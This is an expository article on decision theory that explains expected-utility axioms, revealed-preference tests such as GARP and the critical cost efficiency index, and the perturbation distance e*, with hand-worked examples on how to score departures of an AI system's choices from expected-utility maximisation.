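# Measuring how far an AI system's choices depart from expected-utility maximisation

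## Choices, utility and the need for a measure of degree

Expected-utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent that follows the theory gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the largest total. People depart from this pattern in well-known ways, and so do large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which now recommend actions and make decisions for their users. Because almost every real agent departs from the theory somewhere, researchers learn little from finding that an AI system does too. The harder question is how far its choices are from maximising expected utility, and in what unit to measure that distance.

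Economists have asked that question about human choices for half a century. They collect one person's choices and work out which preferences, if any, could have produced all of them. Their most widely used score, the critical cost efficiency index, expresses the shortfall from consistency as a share of the person's budget. It is a good starting point, although it measures something slightly different from distance to expected utility.

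### Expected utility and its axioms

A decision under uncertainty has three ingredients: the options open to the agent, the states (the ways things may turn out, exactly one of which occurs), and the outcome that each option yields in each state. The expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σₛ P(s) · u(A(s)),

where P(s) is the probability of state s and u(A(s)) is the utility of what A yields in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who may or may not take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes is the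 same, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. Utilities therefore have to carry information about the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

Lotteries supply that information. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok sits at 0.75. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which also sets out the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944. An agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

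- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B.
- Independence: an agent that likes B at least as much as A still does so when the same chance of the same third prize dilutes both.

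Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a version of Maurice Allais's example, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500. In each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should make no difference, and no assignment of utilities yields both preferences. People who choose this way often stand by it on reflection, so a departure from expected utility need not be a careless error.

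Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in most decisions nobody supplies them. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. In his theory, an option assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage again required a complete and transitive ordering, along with the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence under which an agent comparing two options ignores the states where both yield the same outcome. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms and some further conditions, there is a utility function and a single set of probabilities under which the agent maximises expected utility. Economists read those probabilities as the agent's beliefs. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

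AI researchers care about these axioms because of coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose preferences violate the axioms is liable to choose an option that is worse than another available to it. The best-known example is the money pump, in which an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C pays a little for each swap until it holds what it started with, minus the payments. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work showing that intransitive preferences leave current language models open to money pumps. Some researchers also predict that highly capable agents will have shed such weaknesses and will therefore resemble expected-utility maximisers. This prediction is contested, and testing it requires a measure of how close an agent's choices come to expected-utility maximisation.

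### What a budget reveals

The axioms concern preferences over infinitely many options, but a researcher observes only a finite number of choices. Andrews points out that continuity has no content for a finite collection of options. Completeness holds automatically if preference just means what the agent picks, because a forced choice always produces a pick. Economists therefore use revealed preference theory, whose tests apply directly to finite lists of choices.

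The usual task is the budget choice. In an example with two states, heads and tails, a heads claim pays one dollar if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a tails claim does the reverse. The agent sees a price for each claim and divides a fixed income in tokens between them. Buying equal numbers of both claims gives a sure payoff, while putting everything into the cheaper claim is a gamble with a higher average return if the coin is fair. The experimenter repeats the task at many prices and records the prices and chosen bundles as the agent's dataset.

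Two such choices, each with an income of 100 tokens, are enough to show a contradiction. The numbers are rescaled from an example in Echenique (2021), *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*.

| | Price of a heads claim | Price of a tails claim | Bundle chosen (heads, tails) | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other choice's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice A | 0.5 | 1 | 40, 80 | 100 | 50 |
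| Choice B | 1 | 0.5 | 100, 0 | 100 | 80 |

In choice A the agent could have bought B's bundle for 50 tokens and had some left over, and in choice B it could have bought A's bundle for 80. Each choice implies that the agent prefers the bundle it chose to the other, and no utility function that rises with the payoffs is consistent with both choices.

Write pₜ for the prices in choice t, xₜ for the bundle the agent chose, and pₜ·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if the agent could have afforded xₛ when it chose xₜ, that is, if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. The relation is strict if xₛ would have cost less than xₜ. Bundle xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of one or more direct links leads from xₜ to xₛ. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids cycles that contain a strict link, so if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₛ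 cannot be strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) gave the axiom its name and showed how to test data for utility maximisation without assuming a particular formula for the utility function.

GARP matters because a finite dataset fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP, a theorem the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A condition like "continuous and increasing" is essential because an agent indifferent between all bundles could choose anything and still maximise its utility.

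One direction of the theorem is easy. If an agent maximises an increasing utility function, utility cannot rise as one follows a chain of revealed preference, and it must fall at a strict step, so no chain with a strict step can return to its starting point. The converse is the surprising part. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, give a short proof. When GARP holds, one can find for every choice t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra token in that choice, such that

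uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of choices t and s.

Each choice then defines a plane, uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ), which gives an upper bound on the utility of any bundle x. The lowest of these bounds at each x defines a utility function under which every chosen bundle is the best in its budget. This function is concave, meaning that extra claims add less and less utility. Requiring concavity rules out no additional datasets at this level of generality, because if any increasing utility function fits the dataset, a concave one does too.

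### From a verdict to a score

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and with enough choices almost everyone fails. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 budget choices with three states. Only 20 (13 per cent) satisfied GARP exactly. One person who failed had followed a clear policy of buying nearly equal numbers of all three claims every time. A test that puts this person in the same class as someone choosing at random is too blunt to be of much use. The third state also makes the test stricter. With two claims, any dataset that violates GARP contains two choices that contradict each other directly, as A and B do, but three claims allow violations through longer cycles in which no two choices contradict each other directly.

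Afriat proposed a graded answer in the early 1970s, the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI. The idea is to count a bundle as rejected only if it was cheaper than the chosen one by some margin. Pick a number e between 0 and 1, and say that xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ at level e only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e · pₜ·xₜ, with a strict inequality for the strict relation. Lowering e shrinks every budget for the purpose of comparison, removes links, and eventually breaks all the cycles. The index is the point at which that happens:

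CCEI = sup { e ∈ [0, 1] : the dataset satisfies GARP at level e }.

"Sup" means the upper limit of the values of e at which the data contain no cycle. In the example above, B's bundle counts as preferred to A's when e is at least 0.8, and A's bundle counts as preferred to B's when e is at least 0.5. The cycle needs both links, and the link from B to A disappears just below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. The person with the near-equal bundles scores 0.994. For a longer dataset, a computer finds the CCEI by testing values of e for cycles, halving the range of possible answers each time until it is narrow enough.

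Many empirical papers take a score of 0.8 to mean that the agent wasted 20 per cent of its income. Echenique objects that waste presupposes a goal the agent could have reached more cheaply, and that no single utility function fits these choices to supply one. Treating the bundles themselves as the goal does not give 20 per cent either, because the agent could have bought A's bundle at B's prices and B's bundle at A's for 130 tokens instead of 200, a saving of 35 per cent. Dembo and colleagues still interpret the score in terms of money, but say more cautiously that the agent wastes "up to" that fraction of each budget.

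Polisson and Quah offer a more exact wording, which Echenique accepts. Under any well-behaved utility function, the agent could have reached the same utility in at least one choice while spending almost 20 per cent less. Under the most favourable utility function, it could not have saved noticeably more than that in any choice. So the CCEI bounds the error in the worst choice and is not an average over all choices.

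A smaller defect is that a dataset can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. This can happen when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because the slightest reduction in e then removes the link between them. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero when the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, provided the agent spends its whole income and responds only to current prices and income.

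For the question about AI systems, though, the main limitation of the CCEI is that it tests whether choices maximise some utility function, without requiring the agent to weight payoffs by probabilities. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, draw a pair of choices that scores a perfect 1 but fits no risk-averse expected-utility function. Keeping choice A and replacing B with a new choice C gives another such pair. C has the same prices as B but an income of 300 tokens, and the agent buys 250 heads claims and 100 tails claims. C's bundle would have cost 225 tokens at A's prices, more than the 100 available there, so there is no cycle, GARP holds, and the CCEI is 1.

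If the agent maximises expected utility, no single belief about the coin fits both choice A and choice C, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. In choice A it took 40 heads claims and 80 tails claims, although the reverse would have cost 20 tokens less. That makes sense only if it thinks tails more likely than heads. In choice C it took 250 heads claims and 100 tails claims, although the reverse would have cost 75 tokens less, so there it must think heads more likely. If the coin is fair and the agent knows it, both choices are mistakes, but neither affects the CCEI.

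Dembo and colleagues keep Afriat's method but recompute the index with only expected-utility functions allowed. Echenique and colleagues argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to correct this kind of failure. An agent that maximises expected utility matches the relative value it places on a dollar in each state to the relative price of the claims. That relative price is the slope of the budget line, which does not change with income. They therefore adjust the prices, or equivalently the agent's beliefs, and measure the smallest proportional adjustment that makes the choices fit expected utility. This measure is called the perturbation distance, e*.

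## The smallest error that makes choices fit expected utility

Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility has bought some heads claims and some tails claims. If the last token it spent on heads had added more expected utility than the last token it spent on tails, it would have done better to move a token across. At the best bundle the two amounts are therefore equal, which gives

π₁u′(x₁) / π₂u′(x₂) = p₁ / p₂.

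π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two states, and u′(x) is marginal utility, the extra utility from slightly increasing a payoff of x. The left side is the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which the agent is willing to swap one claim for the other. The right side is the slope of the budget line.

Echenique and colleagues base the perturbation distance on this equation. They also assume that utility is concave, meaning that marginal utility never rises as the payoff grows. For an expected-utility maximiser, this is equivalent to risk aversion. Together, the equation and the assumption imply that the agent must choose its smaller payoffs in the states where a claim is expensive relative to the state's probability.

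The pair of heads-and-tails choices that passed GARP with a perfect score shows why the slope matters. Because marginal utility never rises, the first choice fits the equation only if the agent's odds of heads to tails are 0.5 or lower, and the second only if they are 2 or higher. Rotating the budget lines brings these two requirements together, but shifting either line towards the origin does not, because its slope stays the same.

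### Three places for the error

In choice k, the agent buys xₛᵏ claims on state s at price pₛᵏ. The experimenter announces πₛ, the true probability of s. An error of size e can enter in three places.

- Beliefs: in choice k the agent acts on probabilities μₛᵏ instead of πₛ. Its odds between any two states s and t may differ from the true odds by a factor of at most 1 + e in either direction, so 1/(1+e) ≤ (μₛᵏ/μₜᵏ) / (πₛ/πₜ) ≤ 1+e.
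- Prices: the agent responds to prices εₛᵏpₛᵏ instead of pₛᵏ, with 1/(1+e) ≤ εₛᵏ/εₜᵏ ≤ 1+e.
- Utilities: the agent values its payoff in state s at εₛᵏu(xₛᵏ) instead of u(xₛᵏ), with the same bound on εₛᵏ/εₜᵏ.

The utility function u is the same for every choice in the dataset, but the errors may differ between choices. With a fair coin, e = 0.25 lets the agent's probability of heads vary between 0.444 and 0.556, and e = 1 lets it vary between one third and two thirds. If the errors are in prices instead, e = 1 means the agent may treat two claims as equally priced when one costs twice as much as the other. Only price ratios matter, because misreading every price by the same factor leaves the slope of the budget line unchanged. The correction therefore rotates each budget line around the bundle the agent chose.

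Each version has a history in economics. Econometricians routinely allow for prices measured with error, and random-utility models let tastes fluctuate between choices. A belief error is a natural way to describe an agent that cannot use probabilities exactly. Echenique and colleagues consider one source of error at a time and prove that the three are equivalent. For any e, if a dataset fits expected utility with errors of size e in beliefs, prices or utilities, it also fits with errors of size e in either of the other two.

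The reason is visible in the condition for a best choice. With utility errors, the condition for each state s is

λᵏpₛᵏ = πₛεₛᵏu′(xₛᵏ),

where λᵏ is the extra utility that one more token would bring in choice k. The error multiplies the probability and the marginal utility together, so the equation is the same whether one attaches it to the belief or to the utility. Dividing both sides by εₛᵏ attaches it to the price instead, as 1/εₛᵏ. The bound is symmetric, running from 1/(1+e) to 1+e, so a ratio satisfies it exactly when its inverse does. Beliefs must also add up to 1, which means dividing every πₛεₛᵏ by a common total, but that total drops out of all the ratios and λᵏ absorbs it.

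The perturbation distance e* is the smallest e that makes the choices fit risk-averse expected utility. It is 0 when they fit exactly, and it is finite for every dataset. Because of the equivalence, nobody can tell from the choices alone whether an agent with e* = 1 misjudged the coin or misread the price list. e* is also only a lower bound on the agent's error. An agent that maximises expected utility but misreads prices must have misread them by at least e* somewhere, and may have misread them by far more.

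Letting beliefs vary from choice to choice is different from adopting a rival to expected utility such as rank-dependent utility, in which the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. Those weights follow a fixed rule, whereas the perturbations to beliefs need not follow any pattern. An agent that obeys rank-dependent utility perfectly can therefore have a positive e*, and one cannot tell from e* that its errors were systematic.

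### An axiom that allows for error

The definition asks whether suitable utilities and errors exist, which is awkward to check by hand. Echenique and colleagues give an equivalent condition on prices and quantities alone. It uses the risk-neutral price of a claim, which is its price divided by the probability of its state:

ρₛᵏ = pₛᵏ/πₛ.

The risk-neutral price of a claim is the cost of one unit of expected payoff, so a claim that costs 1 and pays 1 with probability one half has a risk-neutral price of 2. For an agent that makes no errors, the condition for a best choice becomes ρₛᵏ = u′(xₛᵏ)/λᵏ, where ρₛᵏ is the risk-neutral price. Within a single choice, λᵏ is the same for every state, so a state with a larger payoff cannot have a higher risk-neutral price. Economists call this downward-sloping demand.

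Comparing payoffs from different choices is harder, because each choice has its own unknown λᵏ. The solution is to multiply several comparisons together so that these unknowns cancel. Take a list of pairs of payoffs from the dataset, (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on up to (aₙ, bₙ). It is a test sequence if

- the left-hand payoff is larger than the right-hand payoff in every pair, and
- each choice supplies as many left-hand payoffs as right-hand ones.

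Let ρ(a) be the risk-neutral price at which the agent bought payoff a. The Strong Axiom for Revealed Objective Expected Utility, or SAROEU, requires that for every test sequence

ρ(a₁)/ρ(b₁) × ρ(a₂)/ρ(b₂) × … × ρ(aₙ)/ρ(bₙ) ≤ 1.

"Objective" means that the probabilities are known. An expected-utility maximiser must satisfy the axiom. Substituting u′/λ for every ρ splits the product into two parts. The first contains only the λs and equals 1, because each choice appears equally often on both sides. The second is a product of ratios u′(aᵢ)/u′(bᵢ), none of which exceeds 1, because aᵢ is larger than bᵢ and marginal utility does not rise.

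If beliefs may be wrong, each risk-neutral price is multiplied by an extra factor, μₛᵏ/πₛ, and the product can exceed 1. When the sequence is a single pair from one choice, the extra factors form one ratio of the agent's odds to the true odds, which is at most 1 + e. For n pairs, the limit can be lower than (1+e)ⁿ because belief errors can cancel. Suppose an agent facing three states buys payoffs of 9, 4 and 1 in one choice, and take the pairs (9, 4) and (4, 1). The payoff 4 appears once on each side, so its belief error cancels. The product reduces to the ratio for 9 and 1, so its limit is 1 + e instead of (1+e)².

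So cancel every payoff that appears on both sides, as many times as it does, and let m be the number of left-hand payoffs that remain. Each choice still has equal numbers on the left and right, so the remaining belief errors can be matched up within choices, giving m ratios that are each at most 1 + e. The relaxed axiom, called e-PSAROEU (the P stands for "perturbed"), is therefore

ρ(a₁)/ρ(b₁) × … × ρ(aₙ)/ρ(bₙ) ≤ (1+e)ᵐ for every test sequence.

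This argument shows that every dataset within e of expected utility satisfies the relaxed axiom. The converse, that every dataset satisfying the axiom is within e, is harder to prove. Echenique and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the conditions for a best choice into linear equations and inequalities in the logs of beliefs, marginal utilities and λs. By a standard theorem, either such a system has a solution or some weighted combination of its conditions produces a contradiction. If the logs of the prices, the probabilities and 1 + e are all rational, the weights can be whole numbers, so a weight of 3 on the comparison between two payoffs means listing that pair three times. For the unknown λs to cancel, each choice must appear equally often on both sides. The list is therefore a test sequence, and the contradiction means that its product exceeds (1+e)ᵐ. A dataset that satisfies the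 axiom has no such sequence, so a solution must exist. An approximation argument extends the result to all other prices.

The axiom also gives a formula for the distance. For each test sequence with a product above 1, the formula takes the m-th root of the product and subtracts 1. The largest result is e*.

### Computing the distance

Nobody needs to search through test sequences, which are infinite in number. The logarithms that serve in the proof also reduce the calculation to a small optimisation problem. Let vₛᵏ stand for the marginal utility at payoff xₛᵏ. In the price version, the log of the error in state s is log πₛ + log vₛᵏ − log pₛᵏ − log λᵏ, and λᵏ disappears when one subtracts the same expression for another state. The problem is then to choose the numbers log vₛᵏ and a number z so as to make z as small as possible, subject to

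(log πₛ + log vₛᵏ − log pₛᵏ) − (log πₜ + log vₜᵏ − log pₜᵏ) ≤ z for every choice k and all states s and t,

log vₛᵏ ≤ log vₜˡ whenever xₛᵏ > xₜˡ, for all choices k and l and all states s and t.

The first line keeps every error within bounds, and the second keeps utility concave. At the minimum, z = log(1 + e*), so e* = exp(z) − 1. Echenique and colleagues use a general-purpose optimiser in Matlab, but any linear-programming routine can solve the problem because the objective and constraints are linear. A dataset of 25 choices between two states has 50 unknown marginal utilities and 50 limits on the errors. If all 50 payoffs differ, concavity requires 49 comparisons, one between each pair of neighbouring payoffs when they are sorted by size.

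Expected utility does not require the marginal utilities at two equal payoffs to be in any particular order, even if the agent bought the payoffs at very different prices. This is because a concave utility function may have a kink, a payoff at which its slope drops abruptly, and any marginal utility between the slopes on either side is allowed there. An agent that always buys equal numbers of heads and tails claims therefore has e* = 0 whatever the prices.

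### Three datasets worked by hand

Three small datasets, A, B and C (unrelated to the choices lettered earlier), show how e* and the CCEI can differ. Heads and tails are equally likely, and each pair of numbers lists heads first. Because the probabilities are equal, every risk-neutral price is twice the posted price, so using posted prices instead leaves every ratio unchanged.

Dataset A is a single choice at prices (2, 1), in which the agent bought the bundle (4, 2) for 10 tokens. A single choice cannot be inconsistent with itself, so the CCEI is 1. But the agent bought more of the claim that cost twice as much. The reversed bundle (2, 4) offers the same chances of the same payoffs and would have cost 8 tokens, so this is a dominance violation. The pair (4, 2) is a test sequence on its own, with a price ratio of 2/1 = 2 and m = 1. The axiom therefore requires 2 ≤ 1 + e, so e must be at least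 1. An error of 1 is also enough, because every bundle on this budget line is equally good for an agent that thinks heads twice as likely as tails and whose utility rises in proportion to its payoff. Hence e* = 1.

Dataset B has two choices. At prices (1, 2) the agent bought (9, 1) for 11 tokens, and at prices (1, 4) it bought (4, 2) for 12. It could have afforded the second bundle in the first choice, for 8 tokens, but the first bundle would have cost 13 in the second choice, more than the 12 it spent. The choices therefore contain no cycle, and the CCEI is 1. They also don't violate dominance, since the agent bought more of the cheaper claim both times.

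The problem is the size of the agent's responses. If the agent makes no errors, its first choice implies that marginal utility at a payoff of 9 is half of what it is at 1, and its second implies that marginal utility at 4 is a quarter of what it is at 2. No concave utility function fits both choices, because marginal utility would have to fall by a factor of four between 2 and 4 but only by a factor of two between 1 and 9, a range that includes 2 to 4.

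To find e*, write the two errors as the linear program does:

- first choice: log v(9) − log v(1) + log 2
- second choice: log v(4) − log v(2) + log 4

Concavity requires v(9) ≤ v(4) ≤ v(2) ≤ v(1), so log v(9) − log v(1) cannot exceed log v(4) − log v(2). The second error is therefore larger than the first by at least log 4 − log 2 = log 2. Both errors are as close to zero as possible when they split this difference equally, with −½ log 2 in the first choice and +½ log 2 in the second. So z = ½ log 2 = 0.347, and e* = √2 − 1 = 0.414. The axiom gives the same answer. The pairs (9, 4) and (2, 1) form a test sequence with the product (1/1) × (4/2) = 2. No payoff cancels, so m = 2, and the requirement 2 ≤ (1+e)² means that e must be at least 0.414.

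These choices fit an agent whose utility rises by 1 for each unit of payoff up to 3, and by 0.354 for each unit after that. The agent puts the probability of heads at 0.586 in the first choice and 0.414 in the second. These errors are equivalent to changing the relative price of heads from 0.5 to 0.354 in the first choice and from 0.25 to 0.354 in the second, which makes the two corrected budget lines parallel.

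GARP misses the problem because it tests only the budgets in the dataset, while expected utility also has implications for budgets the agent never faced. Echenique and colleagues explain a similar pair of choices by adding a third that nobody observed. Here, the third choice gives the agent of dataset B 13 tokens at the second choice's prices, just enough to buy (9, 1). A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser has no reason to buy less of either claim when its income rises at unchanged prices, so it should still buy at least 4 heads claims and 2 tails claims. Any such bundle costing 13 tokens would have cost between 8.5 and 9 at the first choice's prices, well under the 11 tokens the agent spent on (9, 1). The first choice therefore reveals a strict preference for (9, 1) over the new bundle, but the third would reveal that the new bundle is at least as good as (9, 1). This contradiction shows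 that dataset B is inconsistent with risk-averse expected-utility maximisation.

Dataset C takes the choice in A and adds its mirror image, in which the agent bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), also for 10 tokens. Each bundle would have cost 8 at the other's prices, so the two choices contradict each other. The contradiction disappears once e drops below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. For the perturbation distance, each choice on its own requires an error of at least 1, as in A. Combining the choices doesn't raise this bound, because the pairs that match each 4 with the 2 from the other choice have the product 2 × 2 = 4 with m = 2, which again gives 1. An error of 1 in each choice is also enough, since it makes the corrected prices equal and a risk-neutral agent is then indifferent among the bundles on each budget line, so e* = 1.

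The two measures rank the datasets differently. A and B both have a perfect CCEI of 1, and C scores lower. By e*, B is the closest to expected utility, while A and C tie, even though only C contains an outright contradiction. They tie because e* is only the largest error needed anywhere in a dataset, so a second mistake as bad as the first does not raise it. A dataset with e* = 0 always has a CCEI of 1, since choices that fit expected utility also fit some utility function.

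### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far the experimenter has known the true probabilities. Often there are none to know, as when the states are the possible winners of an election, and the agent is entitled to its own beliefs. Echenique and colleagues adapt the distance by comparing the agent's beliefs in each choice with its beliefs in the others. A dataset is within e of subjective expected utility if there are beliefs μₛᵏ for each choice and one concave utility function under which every choice was best, with

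(μₛᵏ/μₜᵏ) / (μₛˡ/μₜˡ) ≤ 1 + e for all choices k and l and all states s and t.

An error that is the same in every choice no longer counts as an error, because it is what the agent believes. The belief, price and utility versions are again equivalent. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) tests subjective expected utility on experimental data of this kind.

The exact axiom for this case, the Strong Axiom for Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU), predates the distance and comes from *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2014). It differs from SAROEU in two ways. It uses posted prices instead of risk-neutral prices, and it also requires each state to supply as many left-hand payoffs as right-hand ones in the test sequence. This extra condition cancels the unknown probabilities, just as the balance between choices cancels the λs, because each μₛ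 appears equally often in the numerator and the denominator.

For the three datasets, working from the definition is simplest. Let o be the agent's odds of heads to tails in a given choice. At a best choice, o times u′(heads payoff)/u′(tails payoff) equals the relative price of heads.

Dataset A contains only one choice, so the odds it implies cannot conflict with those implied by another. An agent with odds of 2 and utility proportional to payoff fits the choice exactly, so the subjective distance is 0. Preferring (4, 2) to the cheaper (2, 4) no longer counts as a dominance violation, because it is reasonable for someone who thinks heads is more likely.

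In dataset B, the odds are 0.5 × v(1)/v(9) in the first choice and 0.25 × v(2)/v(4) in the second. Concavity makes v(1)/v(9) at least as large as v(2)/v(4), so the first odds are at least twice the second. With proportional utility, the odds are 0.5 and 0.25, so the first are exactly twice the second. So 1 + e = 2, and the distance is 1.

In dataset C, the first choice requires odds of at least 2, because the agent bought more heads claims at twice the price of tails. By the same reasoning, the second choice requires odds of at most 0.5. The ratio of the first odds to the second is therefore at least 4, and a ratio of exactly 4 is possible with proportional utility, so the distance is 3.

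These numbers are on a different scale from e*. The objective version compares each choice's odds with the fixed true odds, while the subjective version compares the choices' odds with each other. Two choices that err in opposite directions are further from each other than either is from the truth. If every choice's odds are within a factor of 1 + e* of the true odds, any two choices are within a factor of (1 + e*)² of each other, so the subjective distance can be as large as (1 + e*)² − 1. Datasets B and C reach this limit, with distances of (√2)² − 1 = 1 and 2² − 1 = 3, while A has a distance of 0 although its limit is 3. An agent with a subjective score of 1 therefore did not necessarily do worse than one with an objective score of 0.5.

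The relaxed form of SARSEU in Echenique and colleagues' 2021 draft gives smaller distances than the definition on datasets B and C, although they state that the two are equivalent. It uses the same limit as the objective case, (1+e)ᵐ, and the online appendix to the later version has the same exponent. In B, the test sequence made of (9, 4) and (2, 1) is balanced across states as well as choices. Its product is 2 and m = 2, which yields 0.414 instead of 1. In C, the product is 4 and m = 2, which yields 1 instead of 3.

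The exponent appears to be a slip. Each limit in the subjective definition involves the beliefs of two choices, so it accounts for two of the surviving left-hand payoffs, but the proof that the axiom is sufficient seems to count only one. With two states, the definition leads to an exponent of m/2, which restores the values 1 and 3. With more states, the correct count is less simple. SARSEU is unaffected, because the exponent does not matter when e = 0. It is safer to compute the subjective distance from the definition, using a linear program like the one above in which the limits on the errors apply between choices.

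| Dataset | Prices and bundles | CCEI | e* (known probabilities) | Subjective distance, from the definition | Subjective distance, from the printed axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1): (4, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2): (9, 1); (1, 4): (4, 2) | 1 | 0.414 | 1 | 0.414 |
| C | (2, 1): (4, 2); (1, 2): (2, 4) | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

### Limits built into the measure

Because the method assumes concave utility, a positive e* can mean that an agent likes risk, not that its choices are inconsistent. Suppose an agent's utility is the square of its payoff, and two states have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and claims that cost 1 and 0.4. With one token, the agent can buy one claim on the likely state, for an expected utility of 0.8, or 2.5 claims on the unlikely state, for an expected utility of 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25. It maximises expected utility by buying the claims on the unlikely state. But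 the risk-neutral prices are 1.25 and 2, so the larger payoff is in the state with the higher risk-neutral price, and e* = 2/1.25 − 1 = 0.6. Echenique and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a risk-seeking maximiser would put all its money on one state every time, which people in their data rarely do. Anyone applying the measure to a different kind of agent has to check whether that agent rarely does so too.

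The method also requires payoffs in money or some other single good. Andrews points out that this makes it more restrictive than GARP, which can handle bundles of many goods.

A less obvious limit is that the quantities affect e* only through their order. Once that order is fixed across all the payoffs, the prices and probabilities determine e*. Echenique and colleagues took two budgets, marked 31 evenly spaced bundles on each, and computed e* for all 961 combinations. They found only five values: 0, 0.155, 0.5, 0.732 and 1. At prices (1, 2/3) with 32 tokens to spend, the bundles (22, 15) and (28, 6) both contain more of the more expensive claim than of the cheaper one, but the difference is much larger in (28, 6). Either bundle gives an e* of 0.5 if it is the only choice in the dataset. An index based on shrinking budgets gives the two bundles different values.

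Small slips can therefore have large effects. At prices (1, 4) and an income of 50, an agent with a sensible, steady policy of avoiding all risk buys (10, 10), for which e* is 0. If it slips and buys (9.6, 10.1), it holds slightly more of the claim that costs four times as much, and e* jumps to 3, one of the worst scores available. The opposite slip, to (10.4, 9.9), would have left e* at 0.

A single slip of this kind can set the score for a whole dataset, because the limit on errors has to hold in every choice. Echenique and colleagues suggest two checks. The first recomputes e* with one or two choices left out, trying every combination and keeping the lowest result; for 25 choices, there are 25 ways to drop one and 300 ways to drop two. The second minimises the average size of the log errors over all choices and states instead of the largest. Both make the score less dependent on one bad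 choice, but they also give less weight to mistakes that may be real.

The prices limit how large e* can be. If the errors are large enough to make the risk-neutral prices within every choice look equal, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent among all the bundles on each budget line, and any dataset fits. So 1 + e* can never exceed the largest ratio between two risk-neutral prices within a single choice. Datasets A and C have a ratio of 2, so their e* of 1 is the highest possible, while B's could have been as high as 3. The same mistake also produces a larger e* on a steeper budget. Buying slightly too much of the more expensive claim gives an e* of at least 1 when that claim costs twice as much as the other, and at least 4 when it costs five times as much. Two agents' scores are directly comparable only if both faced the same budgets, so Echenique and colleagues advise caution in comparing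 e* across experiments.

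## Other measures of distance and what each counts

The perturbation distance e* measures error in an agent's beliefs, prices or utilities, and equals the largest error needed in any choice. Other measures put the error in the budget, the payoffs or whole choices, and they can rank the same agents differently. Three datasets illustrate this, all with heads and tails equally likely. In A, the agent buys 4 heads claims and 2 tails claims, written (4, 2), at prices (2, 1). In B, it buys (9, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 4). C adds to A its mirror image, (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). The value of e* is 1 for A and C, and 0.414 for B.

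### Shrinking budgets with expected utility imposed

One way to test for expected utility is to restrict the CCEI to expected-utility functions. The test reduces every budget to a share e of its size and checks whether a single expected-utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as everything in its reduced budget. The largest e for which such a function exists is the dataset's EU efficiency.

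Calculating this number is harder than defining it. A single choice from a budget line implies a comparison with infinitely many other bundles. Matching the agent's marginal rate of substitution to the price ratio does not help, because the chosen bundle lies outside the shrunken budget. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, solve the problem with a method they call Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains, or GRID:

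1. List every payoff the agent ever chose, in any state, and add zero.
2. Form the grid of all bundles whose payoffs come from this list.
3. For each choice, require the chosen bundle to have at least as much expected utility as every grid bundle in the budget, and strictly more than those that cost less than the whole budget.
4. Use linear programming to look for utilities that rise with the payoff and satisfy all these inequalities.

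The grid is enough because the listed utilities extend to all other payoffs. Each payoff between two listed ones gets the utility of the lower one. Any affordable bundle then has the same expected utility as the grid bundle just below it. That grid bundle is also affordable, so the chosen bundle is at least as good as both. A further adjustment makes the function continuous and strictly increasing. A computer finds the EU efficiency by repeating the test with smaller and smaller budgets.

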